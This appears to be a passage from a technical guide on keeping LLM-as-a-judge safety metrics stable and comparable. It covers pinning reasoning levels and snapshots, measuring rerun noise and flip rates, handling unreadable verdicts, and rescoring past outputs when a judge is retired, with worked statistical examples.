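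A numeric limit on thinking tokens would be more precise than a named level, but vendors are moving away from it. Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error if a request contains a manual thinking budget. Google still accepts budgets in old code but recommends levels for all Gemini 3 models. For most commercial judges, the best available approach is to fix the level and record how many tokens the judge uses.

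### Setting and recording the configuration

Evaluators should specify the reasoning level in every request, using reasoning.effort in OpenAI's Responses API, output_config.effort in Anthropic's API or thinking_level in Google's. They should do this even if the chosen level is the current default. Anthropic states that setting the default explicitly has exactly the same effect as omitting it, so specifying it has no downside.

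Keeping the level constant can also save money. When many requests start with the same long rubric, the provider can store, or cache, that part of the prompt and charge less for reusing it. On Claude Opus 5.5, cached text costs a twentieth of the normal input price. Changing the effort level between requests can invalidate the cache.

Evaluators should request a dated model snapshot, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, wherever the provider offers one, because the model behind an undated name can change often. For example, OpenAI announced new releases or updates of chat-latest on May 5, May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026.

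Automatic fallbacks can have the same effect. Claude Opus 5.5 has safety classifiers for biology and cybersecurity that can decline a request, and users can set the API to retry declined requests on another model. A judge that reads answers about pathogens or hacking seems especially likely to trigger these classifiers, so with fallbacks on, a different model might judge some of the most dangerous outputs. Evaluators should turn fallbacks off and count declined requests separately, or at least record which model gave each verdict.

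Reasoning and the visible verdict share one token limit, so a higher reasoning level needs a higher limit. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, and Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for Claude Opus 5 at xhigh or max. Those limits are generous for a yes/no verdict, but only the tokens the judge uses are billed.

With a low token limit, the judge is most likely to run out of tokens on the outputs it finds hardest, so the lost verdicts are not a random sample. If it ran out on a tenth of the real failures, and the parser recorded those as acceptable, a TPR of 0.90 would fall to about 0.81. A judge could then look worse at a higher reasoning level only because the evaluator had kept the old limit. OpenAI's API marks replies that hit the limit as incomplete, so a program can count them.

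On OpenAI's GPT-6 models, users can set the temperature or get token probabilities only when the reasoning level is `none`, which only GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support. An evaluator using a guard-style judge for a rare failure may need those probabilities to set a strict threshold, so the choice of reasoning level can rule out a method as well as change the verdicts. Google recommends leaving the sampling settings of its Gemini 3 models at their defaults. In both cases, the record should state that the evaluator used the provider's defaults.

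OpenAI's API reports the number of reasoning tokens for each reply. Storing this number with each verdict takes little space and reveals changes that the verdict alone doesn't show. If the median doubles on a new model's outputs, the evaluator can rescore some of the old outputs. If those also take twice as many tokens as before, the judge or its settings have changed. If not, the new outputs are probably longer or harder to judge.

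Reasoning token counts aren't fully reliable. In a reply to OpenAI's *Announcing GPT-5.1 in the API*, one user reported setting the reasoning level to none and the limit to 60 tokens. The user received no text, and the API counted all 60 tokens as reasoning. This is a single report from the model's release, but it is a reason to check incomplete replies before treating their token counts as evidence of reasoning.

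**The published record.** A score is hard to reproduce without the configuration that produced it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stated the reasoning level of the grader in its test of political bias, so outsiders can't be sure of rerunning either test with the same judge. A short record like this invented one would be enough:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Helping someone get into another person's phone without permission |
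| Judge | gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, OpenAI Responses API |
| Reasoning level | medium, set explicitly (the default is none) |
| Sampling settings | provider's defaults |
| Token limit | 25,000, including reasoning |
| Prompt and rubric | version 3, full text attached |
| Parser | version 2, code attached |
| Fallback model | none |
| Dates of run | October 5–6, 2026 |
| Outputs judged | 10,000, of which 4 had no readable verdict |
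| Reasoning tokens per verdict | median 410, 95th percentile 3,900, zero for 6% of outputs |
| Error rates on labelled outputs | TPR 90 of 100, FPR 30 of 3,000 |
| Measured rate | 2.78% |

The record needs the full prompt text and parser code, because people outside the team can't tell what a version number refers to. It also needs the error rates, because they apply only to this configuration.

### Objections to pinning

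Fixing the reasoning level doesn't require choosing a low one. The evaluator can test several levels and then fix the best, which addresses the objection that a higher level would be more accurate than an old setting. Anthropic recommends comparing effort levels again for each new model instead of carrying over the old setting. The evaluator can do this and still keep the chosen level constant afterwards.

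Which level is more accurate also depends on how common failures are in the test set. On a labelled set with equal numbers of failures and acceptable outputs, the invented judge from the start of this section would be right 94.5% of the time at the low level and 96% at the high level, so an evaluator might reasonably switch to high. But when only 2% of outputs are failures, the judge makes 118 mistakes per 10,000 outputs at the low level and 304 at the high level.

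Switching to a reasoning level that is better in every respect still breaks the comparison with earlier results. If the high level had a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.005, the measured rate at 2% prevalence would be 2.39%. That is closer to the true 2% than 2.78% is, but on a chart it would look like a 14% improvement in the tested model. The objection does hold for one-off audits, which have no earlier results to compare with, and for judges that miss so many failures that their past results aren't worth preserving.

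Another objection is that statistical correction makes pinning unnecessary. If the evaluator knows the TPR and FPR at each level, the correction gives the same prevalence at both levels. For the high level in the first example, it gives (0.0484 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03) = 2%, which is the true prevalence. The evaluator doesn't need new human labels either, because the judge can score the same labelled set again at the new level.

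Corrected failure rates can be too imprecise to compare across reasoning levels. Suppose the evaluator has labels for 100 failures and 300 acceptable outputs, and judges 10,000 outputs in each run. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points for the difference between the two corrected rates, if the errors at the two levels are independent. A doubling of a model's failure rate from 2% to 4% could easily go undetected. Using the same labelled set at both levels reduces the margin because the errors partly overlap, but it is still about 1.8 points even if every false alarm at the low level recurs at the high level.

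If the evaluator keeps the low level for both runs, the uncertain FPR cancels out and the margin is only about 0.5 points. This again assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' outputs. Fixing the level is therefore much better for detecting a change, but estimating how common the failure is still requires correction. Correction also requires knowing which level the judge used, since an evaluator who relies on the default may apply the wrong error rates. This is how the first example produced an estimate of 4.3%.

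The hardest objection to answer is that a fixed judge goes out of date. Tested models adopt new styles and people find new ways to misuse them, so a judge's error rates can change even if its configuration doesn't. Fixing the judge can also give false confidence, because a chart made with an unchanged judge looks trustworthy even if the judge no longer works. Nor can a judge stay fixed forever, since providers retire models. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, for example, guarantees that model's availability only until July 24, 2027.

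But following the provider's default doesn't keep the reasoning level from becoming outdated. Google changed Gemini 3.5 Flash's default to medium because it is faster and cheaper while still giving good results on most tasks, and Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code to reduce waiting times. Neither company made the change to help a judge catch a particular failure, so a default may change while a judge is working well or stay the same when it isn't.

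It is better to pin the configuration for a set period and decide in advance what would end that period early. An evaluator might review the judge every six months, and also whenever fresh labels show that its FPR has moved enough to change the measured rate by half a percentage point. At 2% prevalence, that means a change of about 0.5 points in the FPR, which a few dozen new labels won't be enough to detect.

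## What still varies once the reasoning level is fixed?

A judge with a fixed reasoning level can still give the same output different verdicts on different runs, because of random sampling and tiny numerical differences on the provider's servers. The provider may also change how it runs the model, and some verdicts go missing because the reasoning hits the token limit or the parser can't read the reply. Evaluators can run the judge repeatedly to average out the differences between runs, but this doesn't solve the problems of provider changes and missing verdicts.

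### Random sampling

A language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this rule for a judge's verdict:

probability of verdict i = exp(aᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ / T)

Here aᵢ is the model's score for verdict i, the sum covers all possible verdicts, and T is the temperature. Suppose "unsafe" scores 1 point higher than "safe". The judge answers "unsafe" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and practically always at 0.1. If the scores differ by only 0.1, the judge answers "unsafe" 52% of the time at a temperature of 1 and only 73% at 0.1. A low temperature therefore stabilises clear cases much better than near ties. At temperature 0, the model always takes the token with the highest score (greedy decoding).

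A missing temperature setting, like a missing reasoning level, can go unnoticed. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, the open-source safety-evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software called its judge without setting a temperature or a seed (a number that makes random choices repeatable), so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the pass/fail verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about 50% of the time, as often as random verdicts would.

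Setting the temperature to 0 reduced changes in verdict between runs but didn't eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers under five sampling configurations. Even when the judge could only choose the top-scoring token, its verdict still changed between runs on one or two of the seven borderline items. Seven items are too few to estimate how common this is in a full test set, where most outputs are probably not borderline.

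Many reasoning judges don't offer a temperature setting, including OpenAI's GPT-6 models with reasoning on and, according to Tamba, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. With these judges, the evaluator has to accept the provider's sampling and measure how much the verdicts vary.

Losing the temperature setting probably does little harm to accuracy. Li and colleagues ran judges ten times per question at six temperatures. When Qwen3-Next-80B picked the better of two answers, its agreement with human labels was 0.61 at a temperature of 0.01 and 0.62 at 1.0. Its agreement with its own previous run fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.96. Temperature affects numeric scores more. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of an answer's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0 and 1.01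 at 1.0. The mean scores still ranked the answers equally well, but a metric that counts scores above a cutoff could change noticeably from run to run.

### Why greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable

Computers round the results of calculations, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

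A provider's server processes many requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how this affects the output:

1. The batch size changes with the number of requests from other users.
2. A different batch size makes the software split long sums differently, which changes the rounding.
3. The scores of the possible next tokens shift very slightly.
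4. If the top two tokens are almost tied, the other one can win, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributes differences in output for the same prompt mainly to the varying load on the server, in a technical post quoted by Willison (2025). It rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt to Qwen3-8B produced the same greedy output alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of 8 the output differed from the 58th token. Because the test used only one prompt, it doesn't show how often this happens.

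Longer reasoning gives repeated runs more chances to diverge. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 at each token, 4% of 400-token replies would diverge, and 33% of 4,000-token replies. Fewer verdicts would change, because different reasoning often leads to the same answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that in reasoning models, the two most likely tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. Across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, one reasoning model's accuracy on a maths test had a standard deviation of up to 9% with 16-bit numbers and almost zero with 32-bit numbers.

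Evaluators who run an open-weight judge on their own hardware can use 32-bit numbers or software whose sums don't depend on the batch size, but users of a commercial API generally can't choose either.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant argue that a flip at temperature 0 isn't necessarily a fault, because the judge may rate the two options as almost equally safe. Unstable verdicts are therefore worth recording, because they point to outputs that a person should read or to a gap in the rubric.

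### How often judges disagree with themselves

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges at temperature 0 on fixed pairs of chatbot answers, ten times per pair. The flip rate is the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same pair, averaged over all pairs:

| Judge | Flip rate: Arena-Hard | Flip rate: AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
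| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Repeated runs disagree mostly on a minority of cases. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of pairs. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

These figures don't come from safety tests, but Weng and colleagues found a similar range of rerun noise in safety judges, from 0.7% to 6.8%. Ayyagari, who works at Google, ran all four judges on Google's cloud platform and didn't disable caching. If the platform sometimes returned a stored reply instead of a new one, the true flip rates are higher, and caching may partly explain Haiku's steadiness.

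It isn't clear whether a higher reasoning level makes verdicts more or less stable. Ayyagari tested Gemini only at its minimum thinking budget. Li and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step made them less consistent. At a temperature of 0.01, Gemma 3 27B's consistency in scoring single answers to hard questions fell from 0.98 to 0.91. That result may not apply to built-in reasoning, so evaluators should measure the flip rate at the reasoning level they plan to use.

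### Changes behind an unchanged name

A dated snapshot fixes the model, but the provider can still change the hardware and software that run it. Ayyagari points out that the API can report the same version after such a change. Ten repeats on one afternoon won't reveal the change, because all ten use the same set-up.

Weng and colleagues planned for provider changes when they added more reruns to their study. They collected new three-run results at the same time as the six-run results, instead of comparing the six runs with the old data. Evaluators comparing two tested models can do something similar by judging both models' outputs in the same session, in mixed order, so that any change by the provider affects both models about equally.

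### Cut-off reasoning and unreadable verdicts

In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had no readable verdict because they hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching the verdict at the end. Ayyagari thinks the model was stuck repeating itself, probably because of the very small thinking budget, so a larger limit might not have helped. Requiring a structured reply, with separate fields for the explanation and the verdict, reduced the failures to almost zero.

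Step-by-step prompts can cause similar losses. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3-Next-80B to reason before comparing answers to hard questions, 25% of its replies were unreadable even at the lowest temperature, compared with none when it answered directly. Gemma 3 27B had no unreadable replies in either case. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, so truncation may explain some of Qwen's failures.

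How the evaluator counts missing verdicts can matter more than random flips. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 outputs, flags 20, passes 960 and gives no readable verdict on 20. The measured failure rate is 2% if the missing verdicts count as acceptable and 4% if they count as failures. Leaving them out gives 2.04%, which assumes that failures are as common among the missing cases as among the rest. An evaluator should retry these outputs with a higher token limit, have a person read any that remain, and report both bounds.

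Structured replies also prevent some parser errors. A parser that searches for the word "safe" will find it inside "unsafe" and pass the output. Rerunning the judge would reproduce the error every time. But a required format can also change a model's verdicts, so the evaluator should measure the TPR and FPR with that format. If the judge is meant to reason in its visible answer, the explanation should come before the verdict.

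### From unstable verdicts to an unstable rate

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 outputs. It always flags 20, always passes 880, and flags each of the remaining 100 with probability one half on each run. If the verdicts on those 100 are independent, the number flagged has a variance of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 and a standard deviation of 5. The measured rate therefore averages 7%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Two runs on the same outputs would differ by more than 1.4 points about 5% of the time.

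The flip rate in this example is 5%, much like Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In general, for a flip rate F and N outputs,

standard deviation of the measured rate = √(F / 2N)

With 1,000 outputs, rerun noise would have a standard deviation of 0.19 points for the least noisy of Weng and colleagues' judges and 0.58 points for the noisiest. The real noise may be lower if the test set is mostly plain refusals.

Averaging k runs divides the standard deviation by √k:

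| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of one rate | Standard deviation of the difference between two rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 points | 0.71 points |
| 5 | 0.22 points | 0.32 points |
| 10 | 0.16 points | 0.22 points |
| 25 | 0.10 points | 0.14 points |

These figures cover only the judge's noise. The 1,000 outputs are a sample of what the tested model might produce, and a different sample would contain a different number of failures. In this example, the total standard deviation is 0.81 points with one run, and no number of repeats would lower it below 0.63. Judging the same outputs twice lowers it to 0.73, while judging 2,000 different outputs once lowers it to 0.57 with the same number of judge calls.

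New outputs are therefore usually a better use of the budget than repeats, if the evaluator can get them cheaply. Ayyagari likewise found that most of the uncertainty in chatbot rankings came from the limited number of prompts, not judge noise. Repeats are more useful when the set of outputs is small or fixed.

Repeating the judge also doesn't reduce the effect of randomness in the tested model, which may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Only collecting new responses to the same prompts does that. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, for models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, a single response matched the result from many responses 92.5% of the time.

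### Averages and majority votes

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested how many repeats a stable majority verdict needs. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. On average, 13.6% of a pair's verdicts differed from its majority verdict. Yagubyan then drew smaller groups of runs and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50:

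| Pairs | Runs needed for a 90% match | Runs needed for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 stable pairs | 1 | 3 |
| 15 unstable pairs | 15 | more than 50 |

The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so ordinary safety verdicts may need fewer runs. At temperature 0, the share of minority verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to the API, but the order of the answers also varied randomly between runs, so position bias may explain some of it.

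A majority vote makes sense when the evaluator has to decide about each output, for example whether to send it to a reviewer. For estimating a failure rate, averaging the verdicts is better. If a judge flags an output exactly half the time, the majority of 5 or 51 runs is equally likely to go either way. In the example with 100 such outputs, majority voting therefore leaves the standard deviation at 0.5 points however many runs the evaluator adds.

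Majority voting also changes the judge's error rates. An output that the judge flags in 30% of single runs has a 16% chance of being flagged by a majority of five. The TPR and FPR from single runs therefore don't apply to majority verdicts, although they do apply to averages. Rerunning only the flagged outputs has a larger effect. If the evaluator counts an output as a failure only when a second run confirms the flag, the average rate in the example falls from 7% to 4.5%.

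### What repeats leave in place

Suppose only 40 of the 1,000 outputs in the example are real failures, so the true rate is 4%. Averaging more repeats would make the 7% estimate more precise without removing the error. The correction based on the judge's TPR and FPR can remove it.

Even with 50 runs per pair, Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on only 22 of 29 pairs. In a smaller test with 20 runs each, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Ayyagari listed 15 expected rankings of one model above another. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run of every judge. Apollo's finding that a different judge helps more than repeated runs applies here too.

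### What to report

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, and Yagubyan at least ten at temperature 0. Both numbers come from chatbot comparisons, and a safety metric may need fewer or more. The evaluator can run the judge five times on a few hundred random outputs, estimate the flip rate, and use the formula above to calculate how many repeats the full test needs. If a change of one point would affect a decision, a standard deviation of 0.71 points for the difference is too high, and 0.32 is probably acceptable. Whole-reply caching has to be off during this test because stored replies would make the judge look more stable than it is.

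The results belong next to the configuration record. Here is an invented report for the example with 1,000 outputs:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Runs per output | 5, averaged |
| Temperature | provider's default, not adjustable |
| Measured rate in each run | 6.6%, 7.4%, 7.1%, 6.4%, 7.5% |
| Mean measured rate | 7.0% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.5 points |
| Outputs whose verdict changed at least once | 94 of 1,000 |
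| Unreadable verdicts | 10 of 5,000, counted as acceptable (7.2% if all were failures) |
| 95% interval, including the choice of outputs | 5.7% to 8.3%, before correction for TPR and FPR |

Britain's AI Security Institute also favours ranges over single figures. Its statistical framework estimates how much a result depends on each factor, such as whether a person or a language model did the grading. A simple table like this one is enough for most metrics, as long as the evaluator also publishes the individual verdicts so that others can recalculate the interval.

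## How can a judge be replaced without breaking the record of past results?

Pinning a judge keeps results comparable only while that judge is available, and providers retire their models. When an evaluator has to switch judges, the safest method is to rescore the stored outputs of past releases with the new judge, so that each comparison uses a single judge.

### How long a judge lasts

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. It makes an exception for safety or compliance concerns. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*. Google Cloud's *model versions* states no minimum period. Google announces a model's retirement date after releasing the next stable version and blocks new access one month before that date.

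A provider may give less notice than it promised. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on January 14, 2027. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that the company skipped the required notice.

A safety metric that runs for three years will probably need at least one change of judge. Counting from the date in each snapshot's name, Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months, GPT-5 will last 16, and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will last 29. Anthropic's 2025 test of political even-handedness used three graders. Anthropic retired two of them in 2026, Claude Opus 4.1 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November, and OpenAI will shut down the third, GPT-5, on December 11. After that, nobody can rerun the test with any of them through the developers' standard APIs.

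Providers also remove settings. OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which has no minimal reasoning level, so an evaluator who pinned GPT-5 at minimal can't keep that setting after switching. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version dated October 21, 2026, so an evaluator who pinned an older Claude judge at temperature 0 has to stay on an earlier API version or give up the setting.

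Evaluators can also lose the rubric if they stored it with the provider. OpenAI scheduled a November 30, 2026, shutdown for its Evals platform, including the graders, and for the reusable prompts customers had saved on its servers.

A judge that is still available may need replacing as well, because new models produce kinds of output on which nobody has validated it.

### What open-weight judges solve

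An evaluator who downloads an open-weight judge can keep it indefinitely. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) pinned their open-weight judges by revision hash, a code that identifies an exact set of model files.

Running the judge on one's own hardware also prevents unannounced changes to the software around it. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing the system that runs it. The company said the model was unchanged, but API users couldn't choose when the switch happened. An evaluator who hosts an open-weight judge, rather than using one hosted by another company, can test such a change first or decline it.

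An evaluator using an open-weight judge still needs a changeover if a better judge appears, but can choose the date and run the old judge again years later. That later run may rank the same texts differently. When Zhang and Yang ran the same version of each open-weight judge twice, the two rankings had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.68 to 0.82 for most judges, and 0.34 for the least stable one. Much of this variation is ordinary sampling noise, because they used a temperature of 0.6.

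### Newer judges aren't reliably better

If a new judge were always more accurate, an evaluator could at least assume that a changeover improves the metric. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this with four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. They used four datasets with known answers, none of them about safety. These are the accuracies of the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges:

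| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar: 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena: 1,997 pairs | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM: 894 pairs | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict: 200 single answers | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The largest judge was clearly better on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. It scored slightly lower on the other two datasets, though the confidence intervals overlap.

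The researchers then made 18 comparisons between each judge and the next one up on the three datasets of pairs. After correction for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7B to 4B was a significant improvement, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, that step raised accuracy from 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing, to 61.7%. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points, never significantly.

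Two judges with the same accuracy can still disagree on many outputs, so swapping one MiniMax release for the next could affect a metric.

Zhang and Yang looked at the scores themselves. They took 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions and had an old and a new version of each judge rate them. They tried 48 of the proposals first, as an anchor set, and then a larger pool. The shifts below are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores:

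| Replacement | Shift on anchor set | Shift on larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (not significant) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |

The direction of the shift was therefore unpredictable, and the newer Qwen and Mistral judges were not stricter than the old ones. The new Mistral version also had a worse problem that the average doesn't show, which is that it gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read a few explanations would probably have noticed nothing wrong. When asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It could also still tell good from bad on a set of code reviews,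 so a judge that works for one metric can fail on another.

### A changeover in six steps

1. Store every output with its prompt, the tested model's version, and the judge's verdict and explanation.
2. Build an anchor set from stored outputs.
3. Score the anchor set with the old and new configurations.
4. Have people label the outputs on which the judges disagree and a sample of those on which they agree, then decide whether to adopt the new judge.
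5. Rescore past releases with the new judge.
6. Publish both sets of results and mark the break.

The first step is to save the model's outputs, long before any retirement notice. Stanford (2024) hosts a public folder of results for GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 from its HELM safety benchmark, with the requests, the model's answers and the run's specification. Anyone can score those answers with a judge released later. In October 2026, a user posted on OpenAI's community forum looking for archived outputs from the same snapshot.

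Stored verdicts also help if the evaluator misses the deadline and the old judge is no longer available. The evaluator can still compare the old judge's verdicts on past outputs with the new judge's, but can no longer use the old judge to score the newest release or rerun it to measure how much its verdicts vary.

To check that the new judge works, the anchor set needs clear failures, clearly acceptable outputs and borderline cases. Zhang and Yang consider about 24 well-chosen texts enough to diagnose a healthy judge, and their full check takes about 200 judge calls. To estimate how much a failure rate will shift, the set needs a random sample of stored outputs, usually a much larger one. Chosen cases can misstate the size of the shift. In the table above, the anchor set overstated Gemma's shift and understated GPT's.

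In the third step, the old judge should score the set twice, to show how many verdicts change without any replacement. Ayyagari points out that the share of items whose verdict ever changes can only grow with more runs, so two judges' stability should be compared over the same number of runs. Unreadable replies can also distort the comparison. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't log how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of an apparent gain of up to 32 points was real.

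The evaluator should adopt or reject the new judge before seeing the rescored results. Otherwise a developer with two acceptable candidate judges could pick the one that makes its latest model look better.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 stored outputs from a model's June release and scores them with both judges:

| | New judge flags it | New judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge flags it | 35 | 5 |
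| Old judge passes it | 30 | 930 |

The old judge flags 40 outputs and the new one 65, so the measured rate goes from 4.0% to 6.5% although the outputs are identical. The shift is (30 − 5) / 1,000, or 2.5 points. Only the outputs on which the judges disagree contribute to it. If b is the number flagged only by the new judge, c the number flagged only by the old one, and n the number of outputs, then

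standard error of the shift = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This gives 0.59 points and a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 3.6 points. If the judges had scored two separate samples of 1,000 outputs, the interval would have been wider, at about 0.5 to 4.5 points, which is a good reason to have both judges score the same outputs.

With the new judge, the September release scores 7.0% and the June release scores 6.5%, a rise of 0.5 points. The 3.0-point gap between September's 7.0% and the published 4.0% mostly reflects the change of judge. With 1,000 separate outputs per release, the interval for the 0.5-point rise runs from about −1.7 to 2.7 points, so the evaluator has no good evidence that the model got worse.

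People only need to label the 35 disagreements to find out which judge makes fewer mistakes on these outputs, because when the judges agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If 24 of the 30 outputs flagged only by the new judge are real failures, and one of the five flagged only by the old judge is, then the new judge is right in 28 of the disagreements and the old one in seven.

The error rates require labels for the agreements too. To keep the example simple, suppose people label everything and find 60 real failures:

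| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged, of 60 | 31 | 54 |
| False alarms, of 940 | 9 | 11 |
| Measured rate | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The new judge is much better, and nearly all of the shift comes from failures the old one missed. In practice, people would label only a sample of the agreements, so the number of failures both judges missed would be uncertain.

### Why rescoring is safer than subtracting

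A cheaper method would be to treat the 2.5 points as a constant, adding it to the old judge's results or subtracting it from the new judge's. For the June release, this gives the same answer as rescoring, because the evaluator measured the shift on those very outputs. For other releases it can be badly wrong, since the shift depends on how many failures there are:

shift = (change in TPR) × prevalence + (change in FPR) × (1 − prevalence)

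Suppose the March release had twice as many failures as June's, 120 in 1,000, and both judges make errors at the same rates as before:

| Release | Old judge | Old judge plus 2.5 points | New judge, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 7.0% | 9.5% | 11.8% |
| June | 4.0% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| September | not run | not available | 7.0% |

The true rate fell by 6 points between March and June. The rescored results show a fall of 5.3 points, but the adjusted results show a fall of only 3.0, because adding a constant doesn't correct the old judge's insensitivity. Subtracting a constant can also produce a negative rate. If the new judge measured a later release at 1.5%, subtracting 2.5 points would give −1.0%.

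Besides prevalence, the difference between the old and new judges' scores can also vary. In Zhang and Yang's pool, the new Gemma version was stricter than the old one on weak proposals, by 0.80 SD, but more lenient on strong ones, by 0.43 SD, so no single correction can fit both groups. For Qwen and Gemma, even a linear formula fitted to the whole pool accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved.

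After the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two versions put 33% of research proposals on opposite sides of the cutoff. A more flexible adjustment, fitted on the anchor set, reduced this to 19%. These percentages come from quality ratings and may not carry over to safety verdicts, but a new judge that is stricter about medical advice and more lenient about fiction could easily cause the same problem.

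Rescoring past releases with the new judge is often affordable. Apollo reported a cost of $0.19 per session for Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge of coding agents. At that rate, rescoring 12 releases of 1,000 sessions each would cost $2,280, and short chatbot answers should cost much less. If that is too expensive, rescoring a random sample from each release is better than adjusting all the old scores by one constant.

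Rescoring works only if the new judge is as accurate on old outputs as on new ones. A judge might be more lenient towards the style of recent models, which would make progress look faster than it was. Labelling a few dozen flagged outputs from the oldest and newest releases would show whether the share of false alarms differs greatly between them.

### Separating the judge's effect from the model's

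With several judges and releases, comparing pairs of percentages becomes unwieldy. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe the UK AI Security Institute's statistical framework, which estimates all the effects together. Their basic model treats each score as depending on who graded the output and which model wrote it. For yes/no verdicts, it can be written as

log-odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁ × judge + β₂ × release

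The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). "Judge" is +1 for the new judge and −1 for the old one, and "release" is +1 for September and −1 for June. The judges therefore differ by 2β₁ in log-odds, and the releases by 2β₂. For scores from 1 to 10, the framework uses the same sum to place each output on a continuous scale and estimates the cutpoints that divide the scale into ten scores.

In the example, the log-odds are −3.18 for the old judge on June (4.0%), −2.67 for the new judge on June (6.5%) and −2.59 for the new judge on September (7.0%). The judge effect is 0.51 and the release effect is 0.08, so the judge accounts for most of the apparent rise. Without the rescored June result, only the 4.0% and the 7.0% would remain, and no statistical method could separate the effect of the new judge from a change in the model.

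The model also predicts that the old judge would have flagged about 4.3% of the September outputs, which the evaluator can check if that judge is still available. Suppose it flags 6.0%. The rise since June would then be 2.0 points according to the old judge and 0.5 according to the new one, so at least one of them treats the two releases differently. The framework accounts for this with a separate term for each combination of judge and model. Dubois and colleagues use these terms to look for judges that favour models from their own family.

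The framework can also include a term for each item, such as a test question, and a term for each combination of judge and item. The item term captures whether a question tends to get low or high scores from every judge. The judge-item term shows whether a judge is unusually strict on particular questions, in which case subtracting one constant would be wrong. Because the method is Bayesian, every estimate comes with a range of plausible values. When failures are rare, the ranges for single items will be very wide.

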